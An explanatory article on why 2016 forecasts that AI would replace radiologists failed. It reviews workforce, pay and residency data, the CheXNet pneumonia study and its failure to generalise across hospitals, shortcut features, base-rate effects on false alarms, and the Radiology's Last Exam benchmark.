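# Why early predictions that AI would replace radiologists failed, and what that teaches about forecasting AI

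## What radiologists do and what was predicted in 2016

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and ultrasound, to find disease and follow it over time. In 2016 several prominent people in artificial intelligence and medicine predicted that software would soon take over this interpretation. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, they earn more, and a human still signs the report on most scans.

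People now regularly cite the episode in arguments about AI and work, usually as a warning against forecasts of job loss. How well it supports that warning depends on why the forecast failed. Many steps lie between a program scoring well on a test and a doctor losing their job, and the forecast could have been wrong about any of them.

### One scan, from order to report

When a patient is losing weight for no obvious reason, a doctor might order a CT scan of the abdomen, in which a machine takes X-rays from many angles and a computer assembles them into cross-sections. A radiologist may first check the order and change the protocol, which sets details such as the region to scan and whether to inject a contrast dye. A radiologic technologist then positions the patient and runs the machine. The 2016 predictions did not concern technologists, who are not doctors. Their job does not require a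 bachelor's degree, as O'Donnell and Jones (2026) note in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

The images arrive in a queue on the radiologist's screen. Hundreds of diagnoses could explain the weight loss, and the radiologist has to notice any that show on the images. If there is a mass in the pancreas, whether it looks like cancer depends partly on whether it has grown. The radiologist therefore calls up an ultrasound from four months ago and an MRI from two years ago and tries to compare them with the new images, though each was made with a different technique. The patient's history matters too. In *Premature Autopsy* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter remembers a chest radiologist in the early years of AIDS who would call the same faint smudge on an X-ray normal if the patient was a straight man of 50 and a deadly pneumonia if he was a gay man of 26.

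The radiologist then dictates and signs a report describing the findings and their likely meaning. If a finding is serious, the radiologist may call the treating doctor, and they may decide together what to do next, such as a biopsy. The predictions concerned the middle of this process, from reading the images to writing the report.

Qualifying for that work takes a long time. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 counted four years of medical school after college, a year of general medicine, four years of radiology residency and one or two years in a subspecialty. Someone who entered medical school in the autumn of 2016 would finish training in 2026 or 2027.

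### What software can do on that path

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a human reader to check. Many American radiologists bought it for mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, well before the current wave of AI. A triage tool moves urgent scans up the list but leaves the reading to the radiologist. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes newer products that measure tumours or produce a preliminary interpretation. Assistive AI, such as CAD, is software whose output a doctor must review before it counts. In autonomous reading, AI issues the report without a doctor looking at the scan.

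Only autonomous reading removes the radiologist from the process entirely. Assistive tools could still shrink the profession if they let each radiologist read many more scans, but the time they save varies by tool. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a modelling study from December 2025, projected very little reduction in workload from the detection and triage products already on the market and rather more from software that drafts reports.

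Claims that a program "beats" radiologists usually rest on two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. If 1,000 people have a chest scan and 20 of them have lung cancer, a program that flags 18 of the 20 has a sensitivity of 90 percent. If it also clears 882 of the 980 people without lung cancer, its specificity is 90 percent too. But the other 98 are false alarms, so fewer than one in six of the people it flags have cancer. Knowable Magazine points out that most diseases are uncommon, so any test for them will tend to produce many false alarms. A high score on either number means little alone, because a developer can usually raise one by letting the other fall.

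A reader with a better score can also miss things that the other catches. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz described to the magazine a hypothetical program that finds 95 percent of lung nodules, where radiologists find 90 percent. The radiologists would still find some of the 5 percent that the program missed, because the two make different mistakes.

### Why radiology looked easy to automate

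People expected AI to replace radiologists because of the form of their work, even though radiologists are among the most highly trained and best-paid people in a hospital. Normally, as Quartz remarked in 2023, one would expect machines to take over less skilled work first. Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016), in *Predicting the Future*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, pointed out that radiologists work largely with digitized images, which can be fed straight into an algorithm. Much of the rest of a patient's record is free text, which computers in 2016 could hardly use. Hospitals had also stored decades of these images, and machine learning needs a great many examples to find its rules.

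Radiology also offered clear right answers. A tumour is malignant or benign, and a biopsy can often settle which. Obermeyer and Emanuel contrasted this with sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis, where doctors lack a clear standard for who has the disease, so a program has no reliable answers to learn from. Clear answers make it possible to build a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases used to score programs and sometimes doctors. Radiologists already test one another in a similar way. In one part of the British qualifying examination, according to *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, candidates have 35 minutes to report on 30 radiographs and must get 27 right.

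The timing also made the predictions more believable. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, had recently transformed the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into categories such as dogs and planes. Reading a chest X-ray did not seem a great leap from telling dogs apart. Emanuel, an oncologist who helped design the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform, told radiologists that reading a CT scan was much easier than driving because no deer run out into the picture.

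Each of these advantages was real but smaller than it looked. Hospitals had huge collections of images, but the radiologist Eliot Siegel observed in *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* (Siegel and Schilling, 2017) that they carried almost no annotation of what was where in each image; one of the better public sets had about 1,000 cases, with only the lung nodules marked. Yes-or-no questions also make up only part of the job. *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019) cites a catalogue of radiological diagnoses and observations with nearly 20,000 terms, and the British rapid-reporting test is one of three parts of the final examination.

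### The predictions

The Economist published the earliest of the well-known forecasts on 25 June 2016, in a special report on automation. In it, Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research project, said that radiologists, despite their training, might already be "in greater danger of being replaced by a machine" than their executive assistants. Siegel and Schilling quote the statement, which compares two risks and sets no date. Langlotz restates it more strongly, as a forecast that AI would replace the radiologist before the assistant. Even the comparison is open to doubt, because software that suggests replies to routine e-mails can fully automate one of an assistant's regular tasks, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) noted in *Artificial Intelligence*.

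On 29 September, Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote that machine learning "will displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" (pathologists examine tissue, often under a microscope) and that machine accuracy "will soon exceed that of humans". They expected this to take "years, not decades". Theirs was the most carefully argued of the predictions, and their article included one reason to doubt it. They warned that algorithms can rely on accidental patterns in their data and then look far better than they are, and they called for tests on patients from other populations or periods.

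On 11 October the Harvard Business Review published *Technology will replace many doctors, lawyers, and other professionals* by Richard and Daniel Susskind of Oxford. They wrote about the professions in general, arguing that when professional work is broken into its parts, "many of the tasks involved turn out to be routine and process-based" and require no judgment, creativity or empathy. Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, later presented the same idea as a choice between two futures, one in which technology makes professionals more efficient and another in which machines gradually take over their tasks.

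Hinton's remark came last and became the most famous. He made it on 27 October 2016 at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, a conference that Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, held at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better ...", then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

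Retellings often omit the ten-year qualification. Wachter's version does, and so does the study of the British examination, which tested an AI system on the ground that Hinton's five years were up. With the ten years included, the outer limit of the forecast fell on 27 October 2026.

Hinton's remark followed from a general rule he stated the same year, that deep learning will probably beat the existing methods wherever there is something to predict and plenty of data. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that none of the other AI researchers on stage objected. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, an essay on what the case can teach, nonetheless treats the remark as offhand or as a hope, and a comment on a conference panel is not a formal forecast. Hinton has since conceded, according to The Decoder,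 that he focused too narrowly on image analysis. The forecast does not rest on his remark alone, since Obermeyer and Emanuel had made much the same claim in writing a month earlier.

*Deep Learning for Medical Image Processing* (2017), a survey of the field, reported that most researchers expected intelligent machines to do most diagnosis within 15 years, but predicted slower progress in medical imaging than in other uses of image recognition. Such predictions also reached young doctors. In December 2017 Ng shared a letter from a trainee three years into radiology who asked whether to quit, and Axios covered it under the headline *Should this radiology student quit school?* Siegel had received dozens of similar questions by then.

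### Dissent at the time

Many radiologists disagreed, including some who expected a lot from AI. Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital addressed the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) a month after Hinton spoke. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that he thought machine intelligence might surpass that of all humans combined by about 2029, but still expected radiologists to become "centaur diagnosticians", half human and half machine, who would do more with the software than without it.

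Siegel was blunter and called the predictions "absolute nonsense". In Siegel's view, replacing a radiologist would take general AI, which was at least 20 years away and perhaps more than 100. Siegel also argued that even if a robot that read scans as well as a radiologist existed in 2017, the data and testing for regulatory clearance could take as many as 20 years, and it was unclear who would insure the manufacturer or be held liable for a mistake.

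Unlike both men, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had no profession to defend. Their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) responded directly to Hinton's statement. It treats current AI as a technology for prediction, in the statistical sense of using available data to fill in missing information. Diagnosis from an image fits that description well, but a decision also requires someone to gather the data, judge the value of each possible outcome, and act. The book therefore listed five roles that would stay with humans in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during medical procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overriding the machine's recommendation, perhaps because of information unavailable to the machine.

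The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill the roles on the list. The economists argued that a lower price for prediction hurts workers whose core skill is prediction and helps those whose core skill is something else. The dispute was therefore about whether prediction is a radiologist's core skill. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, as Gans later noted, but it could be the work that hospitals pay them for.

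### Four claims in one remark

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, about what AI would be able to do, from the prescription that training should stop, which rests on much that lies outside a computer scientist's expertise. It is useful to divide the remark further, into four claims:

1. AI will read images better than radiologists.
2. AI will then do the reading.
3. Fewer radiologists will be needed.
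4. Training should therefore stop.

Hinton stated only the first and last of these claims. His coyote comparison implies the two in between, and a listener who accepts that the software will be better hardly notices assuming them. But better software will take over the reading only if it also performs well in ordinary hospitals, and if regulators, insurers and whoever pays for the scan allow it to work without a doctor. Even then, the need for radiologists will fall only if reading is most of their work and cheaper reading does not lead to many more scans. The other forecasters stopped at different claims. Obermeyer and Emanuel predicted that machines would take over much of the work, which is the second claim, but did not say how many radiologists would be left.

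The advice to stop training radiologists would be sound only if the need for them fell faster than older radiologists retired, and early enough to affect people who had yet to qualify. Training too many would leave some doctors with poorer prospects than they had hoped for, while training too few would leave patients waiting. If a country stopped training radiologists and then reversed the decision, the first new ones would qualify five to eleven years later, depending on whether it had closed the residencies or turned students away from medical school.

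## What happened to radiologists after 2016

The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent over the past ten years, according to the health economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the profession has grown only slightly faster than the population. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, the country had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12 percent more than in 2010, but the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

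Some employers expanded much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has enlarged its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. A famous hospital can hire radiologists away from others, so Mayo's growth is weak evidence of national demand. But it does show that a hospital can add radiology staff while using AI widely, since Mayo uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology.

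### Pay, vacancies and training places

The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to a survey by the medical website Medscape. Only about 177 of the nearly 6,000 doctors who answered were radiologists, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable (Radiology Business, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). A survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, had nearly 23,000 respondents and found a rise of 6.6 percent (AuntMinnie, *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*).

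The trend in pay is clearer over the longer term. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa gives a lower average for 2025, $520,000, and says it is 48 percent higher than in 2015. That implies about $350,000 in 2015, the same as Medscape found in 2011, so pay seems to have been flat before the predictions and risen after them. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third between 2015 and 2025, so radiologists gained something like 10 to 20 percent in real terms, depending on which 2025 average is right.

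Employers also have trouble filling posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that RadBoard, a recruiting platform for radiologists, counted 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been up for more than 60 days. The total is nearly one advertisement for every five practicing radiologists, so some are probably duplicates or offers of temporary work. The shortfall of 600 sometimes cited for the San Francisco Bay Area refers to technologists, not radiologists, according to O'Donnell and Jones.

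Hospitals also kept training radiologists. Medical graduates in the United States get their residency places through the Match, an annual national process that pairs applicants with programmes. Diagnostic radiology offered 1,208 places in 2025, a record at the time, and 1,239 in 2026, according to NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). Interventional radiology, whose doctors use imaging to guide procedures such as unblocking arteries, brings the 2026 total to 1,478, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

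### The British shortage

The National Health Service employs most radiologists in Britain, and the Royal College of Radiologists surveys every department each year. Its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put the shortfall of consultants, the fully qualified senior doctors, at 32 percent, up from 29 percent in 2024. Britain had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, and the College estimated that the country needed 2,313 more.

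This shortfall of 2,313 is the gap between the staff hospitals have and the staff the College thinks safe care requires, not the number of open jobs. During 2025, 38 percent of departments had a recruitment freeze. One doctor who passed the final radiology examination that March didn't find a post until December because hospitals kept cancelling vacancies for lack of money. The College also campaigns for more posts and has changed its method over the years. Hospital spending is harder to dispute. In 2025 hospitals paid £362 million for outside companies, extra shifts and temporary doctors to get scans read, more than twice the 2021 figure and enough for over 3,000 consultant salaries.

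### How many radiologists use AI

The British census is also the best evidence on AI use, since every department answered. Data collection began in September 2025, and the questions covered the previous 12 months. Three-quarters of departments used AI: 58 percent to help interpret images, 41 percent to help produce them, 26 percent to decide which scans to read first, and 11 percent to draft reports.

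Few departments said AI had reduced their workload. Among those using it for interpretation, 13 percent reported less work, 15 percent reported more, and nearly all the rest reported no change. Report drafting, the least common of these uses, had the highest share reporting less work, at 24 percent. The doctors who run the departments gave these answers from their own judgment, without timing anyone's work, and some of the tools were still new to them. A department that uses AI on one kind of scan also counts the same as one that uses it on most kinds.

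American radiologists describe a similar problem. Langlotz said in July 2026 that detection and triage tools can slow a radiologist down because someone has to check every mark to find the false ones (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). Figures on how many individual radiologists use AI are less reliable. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate of 48 percent, and a 2025 survey in which only 19 percent of those who had begun using or piloting AI in radiology reported a high degree of success, but does not give the country or design of either. Radiologists were among the doctors who used AI most in Doximity's 2026 survey, though that could include chatbots and dictation software as well as programs that read scans.

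### Scoring the four claims

Hinton's claim that AI would read images better than radiologists has held up best. Knowable Magazine (2026) concluded that doctors now have AI that "matches or exceeds their performance", and companies sell models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. The claim came true within Hinton's ten years for many specific findings on test sets, but AI performs less impressively in ordinary hospitals.

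In 2016, Obermeyer and Emanuel expected AI to take over reading scans in "years, not decades". A decade later, that prediction has mostly failed. Most departments that use AI for interpretation use it to help a radiologist, who still writes and signs the report.

So far the need for radiologists has not fallen either. For it to have fallen, the figures on headcount, real pay and unfilled jobs would all have to be misleading in the same direction. The advice to stop training radiologists turned out worst. A doctor who followed it in 2017 and chose another specialty gave up a career in which pay was about to rise and employers would soon compete for staff.

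According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

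The record supports part of Hinton's correction. He did speak too broadly, but his advice about whom to train cannot have been only about image analysis. His timing was closest on image analysis, and his larger mistake was to assume that job losses would follow. He was right about the direction of AI use, which has spread through radiology departments. But he also compared radiologists to a coyote about to fall, and their number has risen.

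His new forecast also differs from the old one in that it has radiologists working with AI. That is much closer to the "centaur" that Dreyer described to radiologists in 2016 than to his own earlier image of a coyote in mid-air. The new forecast may well prove right, though it will be hard to prove wrong because it has no date, and the British answers on workload so far offer little support for the gain in efficiency.

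### Why more radiologists does not mean AI saved no work

The number of radiologists a country needs depends on how many scans it does, how long a radiologist spends on each, how much other work radiologists have, and how many hours they work. Suppose scans increase by 25 percent, roughly the growth in American caseloads that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports between 2018 and early 2025. If AI cut the time per scan by 10 percent, the hours needed for reading would still rise by 12.5 percent (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125), compared with 25 percent without AI. Hospitals would still be hiring, and their headcounts wouldn't show that AI was replacing a good deal of labour.

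Headcount is also slow to change. About 1,200 people a year start training in a profession of nearly 40,000, and they take at least five years to finish, so today's numbers mostly reflect decisions hospitals made before 2021. If AI had become able to read most scans unaided in 2025, the headcount for 2026 would be much the same. Training places are limited too. Many depend on federal money, and the American College of Radiology has urged Congress to give radiology priority when it funds more of them, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*.

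Pay responds faster, which makes it better evidence. Its rise suggests that demand for radiologists grew faster than their number, which would be unlikely if AI had made many of them unnecessary. But a shortage raises pay with or without AI. Radiologists may also be earning more partly because they are doing more work. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each radiologist has to read more studies every year while the payment per study keeps falling.

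It would be much more useful to measure radiologist time per scan before and after a department adopts AI, and to compare the change with that in similar departments that did not adopt it. The measurements would have to separate the kinds of scan. In Britain, complex scans such as CT and MRI grew from 22 percent of the total in 2019 to 28 percent, and they can take far longer to report than a plain X-ray. Average time per scan could therefore rise even if AI saved time on every kind. The measurements would also have to count overtime, since a department can report more scans per radiologist by having its staff work longer hours.

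### Did the forecasts put students off?

Some radiologists blame the predictions for today's shortage. Raj Chopra, a radiologist and chief medical officer of the software company Merge, said Obermeyer and Emanuel's article "had a huge influence on those who wanted to go into radiology" and reduced their numbers (*AI that once angered radiologists is now their hope for work relief*, Health Data Management).

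Figures from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, allow a partial check. They cover diagnostic radiology and start with the 2018 Match, for which students applied in autumn 2017, so they include no year before the predictions.

| Match year | Training places | Places left unfilled | Places per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 55 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 | 61 |
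| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 64 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 | 60 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 50 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 | 52 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 20 | 57 |

These ratios imply about 2,000 applicants in 2018, 1,800 in 2020 and 2,350 in 2023. Interest dipped in the first few years after Hinton's remark, perhaps partly because of fear of AI, then recovered strongly around the end of his five-year forecast.

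The number of applicants has fallen again since 2023. APDR found 15.5 percent fewer applicants for 2026 than for 2023, while the number of applicants to all American residencies fell by only about 2 percent, so something specific to radiology was putting students off. The 2023 group was the last to apply before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI may have contributed to the decline, but the timing does not prove that it did. The radiologist Francis Deng thinks that uncertainty about AI may explain part of the recent decline, along with the economics of the specialty, according to RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026). British students do not seem to have been put off. The Royal College of Radiologists counted about 4 applicants per training post in 2013 and 11 in 2025.

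Even if the forecasts scared students away, they can hardly have caused the American shortage of radiologists. Between 2018 and 2025, only 105 of the 9,248 radiology places in the Match went unfilled, or about 1 percent. Radiology always had more applicants than places, so if some students were put off, others took their places and the number of new radiologists barely changed.

If residency programmes had taken Hinton's advice and offered no places from the 2018 Match onwards, the United States would have lost four years of graduates by the summer of 2026, since doctors who matched in 2018 finished their residencies in 2023. That is about 4,500 people, or 12 percent of the radiologists practising in 2022. To make up for them, the remaining radiologists would each have had to do about 13 percent more work. Hospitals would have lost residents even sooner, and residents read scans under supervision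 while they train. There were 5,630 residents in 2024.

A shortage that severe might have pushed hospitals to adopt AI faster. If it had not, and the programmes had reopened in the 2027 Match, after Hinton's ten years were up, the gap would have kept growing until their first graduates finished in 2032. By then it would have reached about 10,500 radiologists, more than a quarter of the 2022 workforce.

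## Why high test scores did not carry over to hospitals

AI began to match radiologists on test sets about a year after Hinton's remark. In November 2017 a group at Stanford released CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and reported that it did so "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". People still cite the result, but it had several of the weaknesses that later kept high scores from carrying over to hospitals.

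### How CheXNet beat four radiologists

CheXNet takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability that the patient has pneumonia. To build it, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford (2017) took a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 National Institutes of Health (NIH) patients. The labels came from a program that searched radiologists' written reports for mentions of 14 conditions, rather than from people labelling the images directly.

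For the comparison, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience labelled 420 other X-rays from the same collection. No laboratory test or later scan established who really had pneumonia, so the researchers measured agreement. They treated one reader's answers as correct, scored another reader against them, did the same for every other pairing, and averaged the results. CheXNet counted as one of the five readers. The score was F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct:

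F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084, so CheXNet's advantage was probably real but may have been tiny. One of the four radiologists scored higher than CheXNet, at 0.442.

Both scores are low. A reader who caught 43.5 percent of the pneumonias and was right in 43.5 percent of positive calls would score 0.435. The experiment mainly showed how much radiologists disagree about pneumonia when they see a single frontal image and know nothing about the patient. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with each other. In a hospital, radiologists might also have a side view, which up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses require, and they would know whether the patient had a fever and a cough. Rajpurkar and colleagues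 listed both limitations, but later accounts tend to omit them. Even Mousa opens an essay about why such results mislead by stating that CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Many of the training labels were also wrong. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner re-read a sample of the images for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). He found that the pneumonia label was correct in 60 percent of them, or 50 percent when judged by a clinical rule. The label for emphysema, a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs, was correct in 14 percent.

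This criticism of the labels leaves the headline result standing, because a network can learn a good deal from labels with random errors and the comparison with radiologists used fresh labels. It does more damage to the rest of the paper, where Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet on all 14 conditions against the original labels. Its best result was for emphysema, but what it had learned to recognise in those images can't have been mainly emphysema.

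### The same program at other hospitals

Developers normally test a program on images held back from training, as the Stanford group did, but those images still come from the same hospital as the training images. External validation is a harder test that uses data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had done this for deep learning in radiology. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained versions of it on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They then tested each version on X-rays from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana.

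The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
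| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The program did worse at the new hospital in all five possible comparisons, though chance could explain two of the drops. Both were in Indiana, where the test data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a small difference.

In the largest drop, from 0.931 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays to 0.815 in Indiana, the first score was unusually high. The bottom row of the table shows that the same program scored 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either of the hospitals whose X-rays it was trained on. The pooled score was higher because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2 percent at the NIH, so a program could do very well by working out which hospital each image came from. Zech and colleagues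 calculated that a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ignores the lungs, scores 0.861.

They then tested this explanation. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5 percent with pneumonia, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the program scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it got its highest score on patients from the two hospitals, 0.899, and its lowest in Indiana, 0.641.

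### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of the disease. Obermeyer and Emanuel warned about such features in 2016.

Hospitals leave many such traces on an X-ray. Technologists place a small metal token beside the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ from one hospital to another. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They also divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions. On average, the network could identify the hospital from any one of 36 regions, so it did not need the token.

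Training a program for a single hospital does not solve the problem. Another network identified whether images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a program could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers learned how the network distinguished the departments only after re-examining the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

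External validation catches shortcuts that differ between hospitals, but some shortcuts are the same everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and Oakden-Rayner found that 80 percent of the collapsed-lung cases in the NIH collection already had a tube. A program that learned to look for the tube would score well wherever doctors use such tubes, but it would miss untreated patients arriving in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

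Companies were still testing many products narrowly years after these findings. Of the 2024 radiology models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested at only one hospital, according to Mousa. Some tools perform as much as 20 percentage points worse at other hospitals.

### Clean images and single questions

Developers need to know the right answer for each image to score a program, so they tend to keep cases on which two or three experts agree, or which a biopsy has settled, and to leave out images that are blurry, too dark or taken at an odd angle. This removes many of the cases that doctors find difficult. Mousa cites a 2022 study in which a pneumonia program did badly when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it. A radiologist also told her about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because metal causes bright streaks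 on the image.

Test sets can be a poor guide to human performance as well. Mousa describes a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms. It found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy on real patients. When a company reports that its program beat radiologists on a benchmark, the radiologists' score may be as unrepresentative as the program's.

Most products of this generation also do just one task on one type of scan, such as finding lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist reading the same CT has to report whatever is there, including findings unrelated to the reason for the scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of the scans done in the United States.

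A hospital could run many programs on each scan, but the false alarms add up. Suppose it runs 20 programs, each with a specificity of 95 percent, on the scan of a healthy person. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Somebody then has to look at the scan, and the hospital has saved little. Even if all 20 find nothing, the scan may show a disease that none of them covers.

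### When the disease is rare

Even a program that performs exactly as well in the hospital as on its test set can disappoint, because the disease is usually much rarer among patients than in the test set. Developers often put many diseased cases into a test so that they can measure sensitivity without collecting an enormous number of scans. Here is what happens to a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent when it reads 10,000 scans from each kind of population:

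| | Test set, half with the disease | Screening, 60 with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 60 |
| True alarms | 4,500 | 54 |
| False alarms | 500 | 994 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 5% |

The program is equally good in both columns, but screening includes 9,940 healthy people. The program wrongly flags 10 percent of them, or 994, which is far more than the 54 true cases it can find. For half of its alarms to be right, it would have to cut the false ones to 54, which requires a specificity of about 99.5 percent. On a test set, going from 90 to 99.5 percent can look like a small improvement. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms had similar trouble with false alarms.

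Zech and colleagues' figures for Indiana show the effect with real patients. They set the program to catch at least 95 percent of pneumonias, as one might for screening, and it caught 38 of the 39 cases. To do so, it flagged more than three-quarters of the 3,807 X-rays, and only 1.3 percent of those flagged showed pneumonia.

The same arithmetic can make a mediocre specificity look good. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* evaluated a commercial program on 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. The program's sensitivity was 95.4 percent and its specificity only 66 percent, yet 80 percent of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that almost 60 percent of the patients had signs of pneumonia on their X-rays. If only 1 percent had shown such signs, as in Indiana, fewer than 3 percent of the alarms would have been correct.

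A radiologist with the same sensitivity and specificity as a program would raise the same number of false alarms. But radiologists usually know something about the patient and adjust for it, which a program that sees only the image cannot do. The chest radiologist in Wachter's story, for example, judged the same smudge by how common the disease was among men like the patient.

### Radiology's Last Exam

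General-purpose models such as GPT-5 accept text and images and will attempt any question about them, so they are not limited to a single question. Probably the best-known test of whether they can actually read scans is Radiology's Last Exam, from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India.

The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), contains 50 difficult cases, each with one X-ray, CT or MRI image and one clear diagnosis. Readers had to name the diagnosis and got half a point for a partly correct answer. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83 percent and four trainees averaged 45 percent. Of the five AI models tested, GPT-5 scored highest, with 30 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored lowest, with 1 percent.

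The researchers published these results in September 2025. In November the same group tested Google's new model and reported the outcome in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 percent through Google's website and averaged 57 percent over three runs through its programming interface, which ranged from 52 to 60 percent. It correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for an intussusception, in which one piece of intestine slides into the next. With 50 cases, one answer moves the score by two points, but the best model's score had still risen by more than 20 points within a few months.

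The exam was harder than ordinary work in some ways, because its cases were chosen to separate experts from novices and the readers had no patient history. But someone had already picked out the image that showed the disease, which made the task easier than searching for it among the hundreds of images in a CT scan, as a radiologist may have to do. Every case was also abnormal, so the exam did not measure how often readers report disease in healthy patients.

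Version 2.0, from 2026, has 200 cases and tests whether a reader knows when to leave a case to someone else. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. At high confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses as many. Answering "I don't know" scores zero.

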